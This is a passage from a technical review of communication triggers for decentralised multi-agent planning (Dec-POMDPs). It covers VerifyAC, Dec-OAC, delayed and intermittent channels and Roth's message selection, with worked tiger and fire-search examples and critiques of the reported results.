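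The algorithm would put that risk at 50%. It calculates the chance of a match from the common history alone, so it ignores that an agent who has heard "left" has reason to think its teammate did too. The stated probabilities are accurate only when an agent's own observations carry no information about what its teammate observed.

### Evaluating only some of the observations

R-VerifyAC still evaluates every possible observation. A faster version, R-VerifyAC-simp, starts with a subset and calculates upper and lower limits on each action's probability. Suppose the observations evaluated so far have a total probability of 0.7, of which 0.55 favours action A and 0.15 favours action B. The remaining 0.3 could favour either, so A's probability is between 0.55 and 0.85, and B's is between 0.15 and 0.45. These ranges don't overlap, so A must be the most likely action and the agent can stop comparing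 the actions. If they did overlap, the agent would evaluate more observations. The agents can start with different subsets because each continues until it has identified the most likely action.

When observations are continuous, as with camera measurements, an agent cannot list them all, so it draws random samples and estimates an action's probability as the share of samples that favour it. The limits then hold only with a chosen level of confidence, and the two agents may draw different samples.

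### Results in simulated search and rescue

Kundu and colleagues simulated two robots looking for victims on a grid. At each of 200 steps, each robot moved one cell in one of four directions and checked its new cell with a sensor that was wrong 25% of the time. The team's reward rose as it became more certain about which cells contained victims. Each robot always knew its teammate's position. The figures below are averages over ten runs in which the robots started with some correct information about every cell.

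| Method | One-way messages | Steps with a mismatch | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 400 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Never share | 0 | 180 | 1.2 |
| EnforceAC | 250 | 0 | 13.1 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.3 | 225 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.7 | 214 | 1 | 21.2 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.9 | 167 | 2 | 52.7 |
| Relaxed with fewer observations, ε = 0.9 | 167 | 2 | 29.8 |

EnforceAC prevented every mismatch with 37.5% fewer messages than constant sharing. With two other sets of starting beliefs, it sent 40% and 40.5% fewer. Kundu and colleagues report a 40–60% reduction, but in their table the robots still sent about 60% of the messages. The robots were never silent for more than five steps in a row.

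The relaxed check at ε = 0.9 reduced messages by a further third in these runs, and mismatches occurred in only about 1% of steps. The check took longer to compute because the robots stayed silent for longer and had more possible observation sequences to consider. When the robots started with no information about the cells, computing time reached 409 seconds, or 147 seconds with the faster version.

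The guarantee depends on agents being able to send a message when the check fails. Kundu and colleagues blocked communication in 30 of the 200 steps. Robots using EnforceAC averaged 16 mismatches, compared with 21 for robots that shared everything in the other steps. The researchers attribute the difference to steps in which EnforceAC did not need a message, but the results varied widely between runs. MAOP-COMM's agents remain coordinated even when the channel is blocked.

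### Results with data from real robots

A second experiment used camera data from DJI RoboMaster robots. Two robots had to map an indoor space and work out their own positions in it. They planned several moves ahead, carried out the first, then planned again. Their score depended mainly on how certain they were of their final positions, with a small weight on reaching their goals. The table shows averages over 30 simulated runs. The last column gives the score calculated from each robot's own final belief.

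| Method | Communication rounds | Measurements sent | Planning sessions with a mismatch | Score (robot 1 / robot 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 24.0 | 448 | 0% | 12.6 / 12.7 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.2 | 15.5 | 367 | 23.6% | 9.4 / 8.4 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.75 | 14.3 | 349 | 25.1% | 8.9 / 8.3 |
| Relaxed, ε = 0.9 | 13.8 | 342 | 31.0% | 8.9 / 7.7 |
| Never share | 0 | 0 | 38.2% | 5.6 / 6.1 |

These results are much weaker than those from the search-and-rescue simulations. At ε = 0.2, the robots communicated 35% less often than with constant sharing but sent only 18% fewer measurements, and they still made different choices in almost a quarter of planning sessions. With exact calculations, no mismatch should occur at that setting. Sampling is the likely cause. In one planning session that Kundu and colleagues show in detail, a robot estimated its teammate's choice from just ten samples. Two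 robots with different samples can disagree about which action is most likely, and each may then wrongly conclude that it is safe to stay silent.

The scores are also a poor measure of the quality of the robots' decisions. A robot that receives more measurements is usually more certain of both robots' positions, so sharing data raises the score even if it does not change any action.

### Conditions for the guarantee

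VerifyAC's guarantee covers only two agents, and Kundu and colleagues leave larger teams to future work. If agents in a larger team exchanged messages in pairs, each pair would have a different common history, so the agents would not all check the same lists.

As with Roth's trigger and MAOP-COMM, every message must also arrive before the agents act. If a message is lost, only the sender adds it to the common history, and the two agents' checks may then give different results.

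Finally, each agent must know what its teammate did. After an exact check, both agents know this because they know which joint action they selected. After a relaxed check, an agent may wrongly assume that its teammate did as expected. The experiments avoided this problem by telling both robots which actions they had carried out. On a real team, an agent would have to observe its teammate's action or learn about it in a message.

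### Agreeing on a poor action

Agents could guarantee that their choices match without sending messages by always taking an action fixed in advance. Kundu and colleagues argue that their exact check gives a stronger guarantee, because the action that passes it is also the best one under each agent's own belief. That action may still be a poor choice given the agents' combined knowledge.

This can happen in the first tiger case, where the check passes whatever the agents hear. If both hear "right", they reach the mistaken agreement described earlier and open the right door, although listening would be 13 points better on their pooled observations. Both agents hear "right" 15% of the time, so sharing their observations would be worth about 2 points on average. The team should communicate if an exchange costs less than that, but under VerifyAC it stays silent even if messages are free.

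*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* shows the same problem in a simulated search for fires. Two agents start in the top-left cell of a 2-by-2 grid, and each has privately observed that the cell to the right is empty. With only one observation, each agent is still less certain about that cell than about the one below, so both choose to move right. If they pooled their observations, they would be less certain about the cell below and would both move down. R-VerifyAC allows the move to the right without a message.

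In a 4-by-4 version, agents that never communicated made different choices in about half of their planning sessions. R-VerifyAC with ε = 0.8 halved that rate using an eighth of the messages of full communication. But the final results, scored on all the data the two agents had collected, barely differed. They averaged −7.55 with R-VerifyAC, −7.57 without communication and −7.44 with full communication. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that agreeing more often helped little because each agent still chose actions without its teammate's observations.

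## Requiring a minimum confidence in the best joint action

When two agents agree on the wrong cell, each has chosen without the other's observations. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, who set up the fire search in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, designed a method called Dec-OAC-POMDP-OL (Dec-OAC for short), whose communication trigger is meant to prevent this. Each agent estimates which joint action the team would choose if it pooled all its observations, and acts without sending a message only if it is confident enough in that estimate.

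Indelman (2025), in *Towards Scalable Online Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Partially Observable Environments*, places this work in a wider programme of replacing hard planning problems with easier ones that have the same best action. Here the hard problem is choosing the best joint action using all the team's observations. An agent that can identify that action without its teammates' observations does not need to ask for them.

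### The probability that a joint action is best

Agent 1 knows its own history, but not what agent 2 has observed since they last communicated. It does the following:

1. It lists every set of observations agent 2 might hold, and calculates the probability of each from everything agent 1 knows.
2. It adds each set to its own history, which produces a possible pooled history and a joint belief.
3. It finds the best joint action for each pooled history.
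4. For each joint action, it adds up the probabilities of the sets that make that action best.

In symbols, the result for joint action a is

P(a is best | h₁) = Σ P(o₂ | h₁) × 1[a is best for h₁ and o₂ together]

Here h₁ is agent 1's history, and the sum runs over the observations o₂ that agent 2 might hold. The last term is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

VerifyAC also goes through agent 2's possible observations, but it leaves out agent 1's own observations because it predicts agent 2's choice. Dec-OAC includes agent 1's observations because this calculation is about which action the team should take.

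Suppose two robots can each move right or down, which gives four joint actions. Robot 2 has two unshared readings, one from each cell, each either "empty" or "fire". The probabilities in this table are made up.

| Robot 2's readings | Probability | Best joint action after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, empty | 0.40 | Both down |
| Empty, fire | 0.32 | Both down |
| Fire, empty | 0.18 | Robot 1 right, robot 2 down |
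| Fire, fire | 0.10 | Both right |

Moving down together is the best joint action with probability 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72. That probability is 0.18 for robot 1 going right while robot 2 goes down, 0.10 for both going right, and zero for the fourth joint action.

### What ε means

The agent selects the joint action most likely to be best if the probability that it is best exceeds 1 − ε. Otherwise it communicates. The designer sets ε to the highest chance of a wrong choice that the team will tolerate. The agent must be more than 70% confident to act without communicating when ε is 0.3, and more than 20% confident when ε is 0.8. Under the cost-based threshold derived earlier, a given ε suits a team whose message cost is ε times the loss from a wrong action.

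The next table applies four settings to the example above and to two other sets of probabilities.

| Probabilities of the four joint actions | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.18, 0.10, 0 | Communicate | Act | Act | Act |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | Communicate | Communicate | Act | Act |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Communicate | Communicate | Communicate | Act |

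In the last row, the robot has no information about which joint action is best, yet at ε = 0.8 it still acts. The probabilities of the n candidate actions add up to 1, so the highest must be at least 1/n. If the required confidence is below 1/n, some action always meets it and the agent never sends a message. With four candidates, this happens for any ε above 0.75.

The number of possible observations sets a similar limit. If the teammate has made one unshared reading with two possible values, at most two joint actions can have a probability above zero. One of them must have a probability of at least 0.5, so an ε above 0.5 has no effect, however many actions the agents could take. A designer should therefore compare the required confidence with one divided by the number of candidate actions or the number of sets of observations the teammate might hold, whichever number is smaller.

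### Avoiding a mistaken agreement

The simplified tiger problem from the previous section also has four joint actions, because each agent either listens or opens the right-hand door. In its first case, the agents have shared two "left" sounds, and then each privately hears one more sound. Whatever they hear, VerifyAC has them open the door without communicating, although listening would be better if both heard "right". Dec-OAC gives the following results.

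| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Probability, given what agent 1 heard | Joint belief in "left" | Best joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Left | 0.67 | 0.967 | Both open right |
| | Right | 0.33 | 0.845 | Both open right |
| **Right** | Left | 0.58 | 0.845 | Both open right |
| | Right | 0.42 | 0.5 | Both listen |

An agent that heard "left" is certain that opening the door is best, so it has no reason to send a message. An agent that heard "right" is only 58% confident. At ε = 0.3 it communicates, which keeps the team from opening the door when the evidence cancels out.

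At this setting the agents exchange observations unless both hear "left", so they communicate 57% of the time. The team still gains the full benefit of sharing, about 2 points on average in this case, so the exchanges are worthwhile if the message cost of each is below about 3.5. At ε = 0.5, a confidence of 58% is enough, so the agents never communicate and make the same mistake as under VerifyAC.

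Unlike VerifyAC's check, this trigger depends on what an agent has observed, so teammates can infer something about those observations from the agent's silence, as they can with Roth's trigger. At ε = 0.3, for example, a silent teammate must have heard "left". Dec-OAC's calculations do not use this inference.

### The most likely best action can be a bad bet

The ε rule is based on the probability that an action is best and doesn't account for how much the team loses when it isn't. Suppose the agents have shared nothing, each hears correctly with probability 0.65, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. The probability that its teammate also heard the tiger on the left is 0.545. In that case, the joint belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.775, and opening the right-hand door is 6.3 points better than listening. If the teammate heard the tiger on the right, the joint belief is 0.5, and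 opening that door is 13 points worse than listening.

Opening the door is more likely to be best, so agent 1 selects it at ε = 0.5. But under agent 1's own belief, opening it has an expected reward of −4.5 even if both agents open the same door, compared with −2 for listening. A stricter ε makes this error rarer but doesn't eliminate it. For example, an action that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 100 points the tenth time would pass at any ε above 0.1.

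### Whether the teammate will select the same action

An agent can be right about the best joint action and still end up in a mismatch, because its teammate has different information. In Dec-OAC, agent 1 therefore also calculates how likely agent 2 is to select each joint action. Agent 2 would not know agent 1's latest observations, so for each set of observations agent 2 might hold, agent 1 considers every set of latest observations it could itself have received, including those it knows did not occur. It finds the best joint action for each pair of sets and applies the ε rule as agent 2 would. The probability that agent 2 selects joint action a is the total probability of the observations that would lead agent 2 to select it.

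The second tiger case shows why this matters. The agents have shared nothing, their hearing accuracy is 0.7, and agent 1 has heard "left". It calculates a 0.58 probability that opening the right door is best, so at ε = 0.5 it opens that door. If agent 2 also heard "left", it reasons the same way and opens the right door too. If agent 2 heard "right", it knows that listening is best whatever agent 1 heard, so it listens. From agent 1's point of view, there is therefore a 42% chance that the agents' actions don't match.

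This probability measures risk, but neither of the two triggers in the experiments depends on it, so an agent does not send a message just because its teammate is likely to choose differently. The ε rule limits mismatches only indirectly. If the model is accurate, an agent that acts only when its confidence is above 1 − ε will act wrongly less than ε of the time. If both agents select the best joint action, their choices match, so a mismatch requires at least one of them to be wrong. Mismatches without a message therefore occur less than 2ε of the time on average. This limit is 10% at ε = 0.05 and 60% at ε = 0.3, and it no longer restricts mismatches when ε is 0.5 or more.

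### Testing the product formula

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman combine the two results into a single guarantee. Let p be the probability that agent 1's chosen action is best, and q the probability that agent 2 will select it too. Their formula for the chance that both are true is

P(best and selected by both) = p × q

Multiplying the two probabilities is incorrect because the events are not independent. Both depend on agent 2's unknown observations. In the second tiger case, agent 2 chooses to open the door exactly when opening it is best, so the probability that both events occur is 0.58. The formula gives 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34.

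The formula can also be too optimistic. In the two-light problem described earlier, the treasure is behind the left door if the lights match and the right door if they differ. Suppose agent 1's light is green 80% of the time, while agent 2's is equally likely to be green or red. Each agent sees only its own light, and the agents want to open the treasure's door together. They break ties in favour of the left door, and ε is 0.6.

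Agent 1 gives each door a probability of 0.5, which is above the required 0.4, so it selects the left door. Agent 2 expects agent 1's light to be green. If its own light is green, it selects the left door with 80% confidence, and if its light is red, it selects the right door.

| Agent 1's light | If agent 2 saw green (0.5) | If agent 2 saw red (0.5) | True probability that left is best and agent 2 selects it | Formula |
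|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Left is best, agent 2 selects left | Right is best, agent 2 selects right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Red** | Right is best, agent 2 selects left | Left is best, agent 2 selects right | 0 | 0.25 |

In both rows p and q are 0.5, so the formula gives a 25% chance of success. The true chance is 50% after a green light and zero after a red one.

Whatever the dependence between the two events, the true probability lies within these limits:

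max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(best and selected by both) ≤ min(p, q)

The lower limit, p + q − 1, holds because the chance that at least one event fails cannot exceed (1 − p) + (1 − q). If p and q are both 0.7, multiplying them gives 0.49, but the true joint probability could be from 0.4 to 0.7. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be at least 0.95 to guarantee a joint probability of 90% without assuming independence.

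The formula's error does not affect the strongest guarantee. If p and q are both 1, the agents are certain to select the best joint action. The error is also easy to correct. For each set of observations its teammate might hold, the agent already works out which action is best and which its teammate would select. It can add up the probabilities of the sets for which both match its own choice to get the exact figure with almost no extra work.

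### A second trigger for agents that already agree

After the agents have settled on a joint action, they may still have different beliefs. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman therefore add a trigger for deciding whether to share data anyway. It compares what the chosen action would be worth on the pooled observations with what it is worth on the agent's own belief:

Gap(o₂) = J_M(pooled belief, a) − J_M(own belief, a)

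J_M counts only the rewards from the first M joint actions, which the agents carry out before they plan again. Each set of observations the teammate might hold has its own gap. If all the likely gaps are near zero, the missing data would hardly change the expected performance. If the gaps vary widely, this suggests that the agent could benefit from receiving the data.

To decide whether to communicate, the agent averages the absolute values of the gaps, divides by the value under its own belief, and compares the ratio with a threshold δ. According to the printed definition, the agent communicates if the ratio is below δ, which would mean sending messages when the data matters least. The experiments use the opposite rule. In Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's illustrated example, the agents stay silent at δ = 0.15, where the ratio is within the threshold, and communicate at δ = 0.05, where the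 ratio exceeds it. The experimental rule also matches their explanation of the gap's purpose.

The definition needs a second correction. In the fire search, the reward is negative entropy, which falls as the agents become less certain and is never above zero. Dividing by a negative value makes the ratio negative, so it could never exceed δ. The rule makes sense there only if the agent divides by the absolute value instead.

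Suppose the reward depends only on how certain an agent is about one cell. The agent has a sensor that is right 75% of the time and starts with no evidence either way. After one "empty" reading, the probability of fire is 0.25 and the reward is −0.811 bits.

| Teammate's reading | Probability | Pooled probability of fire | Reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.625 | 0.1 | −0.469 | +0.342 |
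| Fire | 0.375 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.189 |

The average size of the gap is 0.625 × 0.342 + 0.375 × 0.189 ≈ 0.285, or 35% of 0.811. The agent would communicate at either threshold.

In this example, sharing raises the expected reward by 0.143 bits because certainty is the team's goal. The rule is less suitable when the reward depends on the state of the world. In the first tiger case, an agent that heard "left" expects 14.9 points if both agents open the right-hand door. Knowing what its teammate heard would change this to 17.7 for "left" or 9.1 for "right". The average size of the gap is 3.8, about 25% of 14.9, so at δ = 0.15 the agent would communicate. But the message has no value, because the agents will open the same door whatever they learn, and opening it resets the problem. Weighted by probability, the positive and negative gaps cancel out, as they always do for a fixed action when the reward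 depends only on states and actions.

### The small fire search

Both experiments used a grid of cells that were either empty or on fire. Two agents started in the top-left corner and tried to become more certain of where the fires were. Their observations were correct with probability 0.75, their moves always succeeded, and each knew the other's actions and location. They began with the same belief, but each then made observations that the other did not see.

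The 2-by-2 version is the case from the previous section. The two bottom cells were on fire, the agents planned once, and agents that relied on their own "empty" readings both moved right instead of down. With Dec-OAC at ε = 0.3, each agent allowed for what its teammate might have seen, and both moved down without sending a message.

The table gives the average final return over 25 runs. An agent's own return is based on the data it had at the end. The centralised return is based on everything the two agents had observed.

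| Method | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Centralised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| No communication | −1.53 ± 0.17 | −1.55 ± 0.18 | −1.37 ± 0.12 |
| R-VerifyAC, ε = 0.3 | −1.53 ± 0.17 | −1.55 ± 0.18 | −1.37 ± 0.12 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.15 | −1.55 ± 0.16 | −1.56 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05 | −1.36 ± 0.16 | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |

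With δ = 0.15, Dec-OAC matched full communication on the centralised return, but the agents' own returns were slightly lower than without communication. Moving down was the better choice only given evidence that neither agent had in full. To each agent, the cell to the right was still the more uncertain one, so moving down looked worse.

With δ = 0.05, the agents exchanged data and their own returns rose by about 0.19. The exchange made each agent better informed, but the centralised return did not change because they moved down in both cases. The exchange adds nothing if a base station collects both agents' data at the end of the task, but it may help if each agent has to go on acting by itself.

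The improvement in the centralised return from −1.37 to −1.31 is small compared with the variation between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that Dec-OAC can find the right joint action in a case built to require it.

Even in that case, the agents may have only just met the ε rule's condition for staying silent. A sensor that is 75% accurate can make an agent at most 75% sure that its teammate's reading was also "empty". If a reading of "fire" would have reversed the choice, the agents' confidence was between 70% and 75%, and at ε = 0.2 they would have needed a message.

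### The larger fire search

The 4-by-4 version had fires in the centre cells. Each agent started with two unshared readings, whose values varied between runs, and the agents planned four times. These are averages over 75 runs:

| Method | Planning sessions with a mismatch | Communication, relative to full | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Centralised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 0% | 100% | −7.44 ± 0.40 | −7.44 ± 0.40 | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
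| No communication | 50% ± 25% | 0% | −7.95 ± 0.28 | −8.18 ± 0.34 | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| R-VerifyAC, ε = 0.8 | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.89 ± 0.31 | −7.93 ± 0.57 | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1 | 25% ± 25% | 12.5% ± 12.5% | −7.89 ± 0.33 | −8.08 ± 0.36 | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| Dec-OAC, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.05 | 25% ± 25% | 62.5% ± 12.5% | −7.76 ± 0.39 | −7.81 ± 0.40 | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

With δ = 0.1, Dec-OAC had the same average rates of mismatch and communication as R-VerifyAC, but its centralised return was 0.10 higher and almost equal to that of full communication. These results are consistent with Dec-OAC's agents agreeing on better joint actions rather than agreeing more often.

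However, the error ranges overlap heavily. Returns with no communication and full communication differ by only 0.13, while each method's returns vary by about 0.4 or more. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as assumed earlier, Dec-OAC's lead over R-VerifyAC is about 1.4 times its standard error. Dec-OAC with δ = 0.05 scored slightly higher than full communication, but chance could easily explain that difference. Running every method on the same starting conditions and comparing them run by run could give a clearer answer.

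Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 increased communication fivefold. The agents' own returns rose by 0.13 and 0.27, but the centralised return rose by only 0.03 and the mismatch rate stayed at 25%. The δ rule applies after an agent has chosen a joint action, so its messages are unlikely to prevent a mismatch in the same session.

The ε rule probably did little in this experiment. Each agent began with two unshared readings that could each take two values, so its teammate had only four combinations to consider. The most likely combination must have had a probability of at least 25%, which is above the 20% that ε = 0.8 requires. The rule therefore could not have triggered any message in the first planning session. Agents could have accumulated more unshared readings by later sessions, which would have made a message possible, but only if an agent was very unsure.

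Comparing the methods at equal values of ε is also not entirely fair. At ε = 0.3, R-VerifyAC could accept an action with a probability of 0.4, provided no other was more likely, while Dec-OAC would require more than 0.7. One method also estimates the probability of a teammate's choice, while the other estimates the probability that an action is best on pooled data. A fairer test would vary ε for both methods and compare their returns at the same number of messages.

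### What the calculation costs

In the first calculation, the agent evaluates every joint plan for each set of observations its teammate might hold. If N₂ is the number of such sets, the work grows in proportion to

N₂ × A^L × S^L × O^(L−1)

where A is the number of joint actions, S the number of states, O the number of joint observations and L the length of the plan. The second calculation also covers each set of observations agent 1 might hold, so the work is N₁ times greater.

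N₁ and N₂ grow exponentially while the agents stay silent. After five silent steps of the tiger problem, Dec-OAC evaluates 32 pooled histories in the first calculation and 1,024 in the second, compared with 64 cases for VerifyAC. The extra computation lets Dec-OAC estimate what the team should do given all its information.

Agents can save much of this effort when the reward depends only on the state and the joint action. They first calculate g(s, a), the expected total reward from following plan a if the world is now in state s. This figure does not depend on anyone's observations, so the agents need it only once for each state and plan. In a problem such as the tiger's, where the state stays the same while the agents listen, the value of a plan on any pooled history is

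J = Σ b_c(s) × P(unshared observations | s) × g(s, a) / P(unshared observations)

Here b_c is the belief based on the common history. For example, suppose the common belief in "left" is 0.845 and both agents privately hear "right". The weight of the left state is 0.845 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.076, and the weight of the right state is 0.155 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.076. The weights are equal, so opening the right door together is worth (20 − 50) / 2 = −15. The agents can reuse the figures 20 and −50 for every other combination of sounds and change only the weights.

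After this change, the work in the first calculation grows with N₂ × A^L × S. For a three-step plan in the two-agent tiger problem, which has two states and four joint observations, this product is smaller by a factor of 2² × 4² = 64. The numbers of possible observation sets and plans still grow exponentially.

The saving does not apply to the fire search, because entropy depends on the whole belief and cannot be calculated for one state at a time. Many information-gathering tasks have the same problem, and the δ rule is most useful for these tasks.

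### Fixed plans and small teams

"OL" in the method's full name stands for open loop, meaning that agents compare fixed sequences of joint actions rather than plans that respond to what they observe. In the tiger problem, a fixed two-step plan can specify "listen, then open the right door" but not "listen, then open the door away from the sound". If agents start out believing the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the best fixed plan is to listen twice, which is worth −4. Agents that pooled their first pair of sounds and responded to them could expect about +2.5 over the same two steps.

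Replanning after each step reduces this problem because the agents can use what they have just heard, but their plans still undervalue actions meant to guide a later choice. In Dec-OAC's guarantees, the "best" joint action means the one a fully informed team would choose if it too compared only fixed sequences.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman tested only two agents, on grids of at most 16 cells. They leave larger teams, more demanding environments and plans that respond to observations for future work. With more agents, each would have to consider every combination of its teammates' unshared observations. Four teammates with 32 possible observation sequences each would give more than a million combinations for the first calculation alone.

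Related work from 2026 has not removed these limits. Kundu and colleagues cite Dec-OAC in a revised version of their article but still restrict their algorithms to two robots. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) notes that a multi-agent POMDP approach offers stronger optimality guarantees, but that computing joint policies becomes intractable on grids of the size it considers.

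*DORA* (2026) uses a simpler trigger for robots that can communicate only within range of one another. Each robot estimates what information every teammate has and measures how much it differs from its own. When the trigger fires, the robot leaves its exploration route to meet the teammate. The robot does not have to predict the best joint action for every possible observation, so the calculation should be easier to extend to larger teams. But a difference in information is only an indirect sign that a message would help, and a robot may travel to deliver data that does not change what its teammate does.

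## Choosing what to send over a slow, lossy or narrow channel

Most of the triggers described so far assume that a message carries everything the sender has not yet shared, and that it reaches the whole team before anyone acts. Many real channels are slower and less reliable. The soccer robots' messages, for example, took half a second on average, or ten camera frames.

Suppose agent 1 in the tiger problem has heard the tiger on the left twice, and agent 2 has heard one sound from each side. Under a simplified rule, both agents open the right door once their common history contains two more "lefts" than "rights", and otherwise listen. Agent 1 reports its two sounds. In Roth's algorithm, a sender updates its own copy of the common history as soon as it sends a message, so agent 1 expects both agents to open the right door.

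| Agent 1's report | Next step | Step after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrives on time** | Both open right: +9.1 | Both listen: −2 | +7.1 |
| **Never arrives** | Agent 1 opens right alone: −8.1 | Both listen: −2 | −10.1 |
| **Arrives one step late** | Agent 1 opens right alone: −8.1 | Agent 2 opens right alone: −46 | −54.1 |

The late report does more harm than the lost one. By the time it arrives, agent 1 has opened the door and reset the problem, but agent 2 was only listening and does not know this. Agent 2 then opens the right-hand door, although the tiger is now equally likely to be behind either door.

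With a time stamp, agent 2 could work out that agent 1 had already acted on the report. The time stamp does not help if the report never arrives. Agent 1 could wait for an acknowledgement before acting, but then agent 2 would not know whether its acknowledgement had arrived.

### Planning for late messages

Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis (2008), in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, built the delay into the plan. Their agents broadcast every observation, and with probability p the exchange finishes before they have to act. They then know the joint belief and choose the best joint action for it. If the exchange is one step late, each agent knows everything the team observed up to the previous step, plus its own latest observation. For this case, the plan contains a rule β that gives each agent an action for every observation it might just have made.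 The value of joint action a is

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + p × F_now + (1 − p) × F_late

F_now = Σ P(o | b, a) × max Q(b′, a′)

F_late = max Σ P(o | b, a) × Q(b′, β(o))

The sums run over the team's possible observations o, and b′ is the joint belief that follows from o. In F_now, the team picks the best next action a′ after seeing o, while in F_late it has to pick the rule β before anyone has seen all of o.

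Suppose two agents in the tiger problem have shared two "left" observations, and each then hears one more sound. Counting only the immediate reward, they can expect 11.1 if their messages about the new sounds arrive in time. If not, their best rule is to open the right door whatever they hear, which has an expected reward of 9.1. If the probability of the messages arriving in time is p = 0.6, the expected reward is 10.3.

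Planning exactly for longer delays is impractical because the computation grows double-exponentially with the length of the delay, so the planner treats every late exchange as one step late. If a longer delay occurs, the agents choose a joint action from their common history alone, much as Roth's agents do, and share all the missed information once the channel recovers.

Spaan and colleagues tested the effect of message delays on two robots that had to meet in a corner of a maze. A plan that assumed instant messages did much worse when every message was a step late. A plan that assumed a 50% chance of delay did well at every delay rate they tried, so a designer who is unsure of the delay should not assume that messages are instant. In two standard test problems, however, delays hardly affected the reward.

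The probability p can also depend on where the robots are. In a smaller maze, one route had a penalty of 0.1 per move and the other had a penalty of 0.15. The robots took the lower-penalty route when messages were always on time (scoring 5.73) and when they were always late (2.61). When messages were late only on that route, the robots took the other one and scored 5.22.

The model assumes that an exchange succeeds or fails for the whole team at once, and that every agent knows which. This rules out the error in the opening example, where only the sender believes the news is shared.

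### Communication that is available only at some times

Al-Husseini and colleagues went further by letting both the state and the agents' actions determine when communication is possible. In their semi-decentralised model, each agent has a timer that gives the time until it can next share information. When the timer is at zero, the agent adds its history to a shared blackboard and follows a joint plan based on the blackboard's contents. Otherwise it stores only its own actions and observations and follows an individual plan. To represent a fixed delay of k steps, the designer lets agents read the blackboard only as it stood k steps earlier.

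Al-Husseini and colleagues proved that this model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP-Com, in which agents choose messages and sending them reduces the team's reward. Seuken and Zilberstein had already shown that a Dec-POMDP-Com can be rewritten as an ordinary Dec-POMDP and vice versa, and Al-Husseini and colleagues showed the same for their model. A designer can therefore translate a problem from one form to the other without changing the value of its best plan.

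Translating the problem into a Dec-POMDP does not make it easier, because planning remains NEXP-complete. The Dec-POMDP version also needs an extra agent to act as the blackboard, a state that includes the timers, and observations that can include whole histories.

The two models also suit different design questions. In a Dec-POMDP-Com, agents can always communicate if they accept the cost. In the semi-decentralised benchmarks, sharing is free but possible only in certain situations, so agents must decide whether it is worth reaching one. The next table gives the values of the best plans.

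| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Sharing at some times | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| **Firefighting** | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| **Mars rovers, sharing near survey sites** | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| **Mars rovers, sharing near drill sites** | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| **Medical evacuation** | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The rovers can survey a site alone, but both must be present to drill. Being able to communicate near the drill sites gave them almost the full benefit, while being able to communicate near the survey sites gave them none. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must pick up and deliver a patient together. They can communicate only when one has arrived and the other is a cell away, but this still gave them 92% of the gain from full communication.

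In the tiger problem, agents had a 75% chance of sharing their histories when both listened, but they achieved only 43% of the possible gain. So when a task needs close coordination, agents can lose much of the gain even if the channel usually works. These are exact results for small problems, and the planner ran out of memory on an eight-step evacuation.

### Sending only the observations that change the action

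A fast and reliable channel may still be too narrow to carry everything. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2006), in *What to Communicate?*, extended their trigger to choose the content of a message as well as its timing. Roth's thesis describes the method in detail:

1. The agent applies the original trigger, which compares the team's joint action in silence with its joint action if the agent sent everything. If the trigger does not fire, the agent sends nothing.
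2. Otherwise, it adds to its message the observation that does most to favour the second action over the first.
3. It repeats step 2 until the message is enough to change the team's action or reaches the size limit.

In the tiger problem, an agent can leave out of its message everything it heard before a door was last opened, and any "left" and "right" sounds that cancel each other. But the two sounds are equally informative, so the problem is a weak test of how well an agent chooses between observations.

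Roth therefore designed another problem. Two agents are on a 5-by-5 grid that represents either Colorado or Wyoming, and they have to meet in Denver if it is Colorado or Cheyenne if it is Wyoming. Mountains are somewhat more common in Colorado. Signs for Pikes Peak (in Colorado) and Old Faithful (in Wyoming) are rarer than mountains but more informative.

Suppose an agent has seen a mountain, a sign for Old Faithful, a sign for Pikes Peak and another mountain, and can send only two observations. Judged separately, the two signs are the most informative, but together they cancel out. Roth's method picks the Pikes Peak sign first and then a mountain, because it re-evaluates the remaining observations after each choice. These are the averages over 3,000 trials without a size limit:

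| Message content | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything unshared** | −3.80 | 3.75 | 12.0 |
| **Selected observations** | −4.01 | 4.50 | 6.44 |

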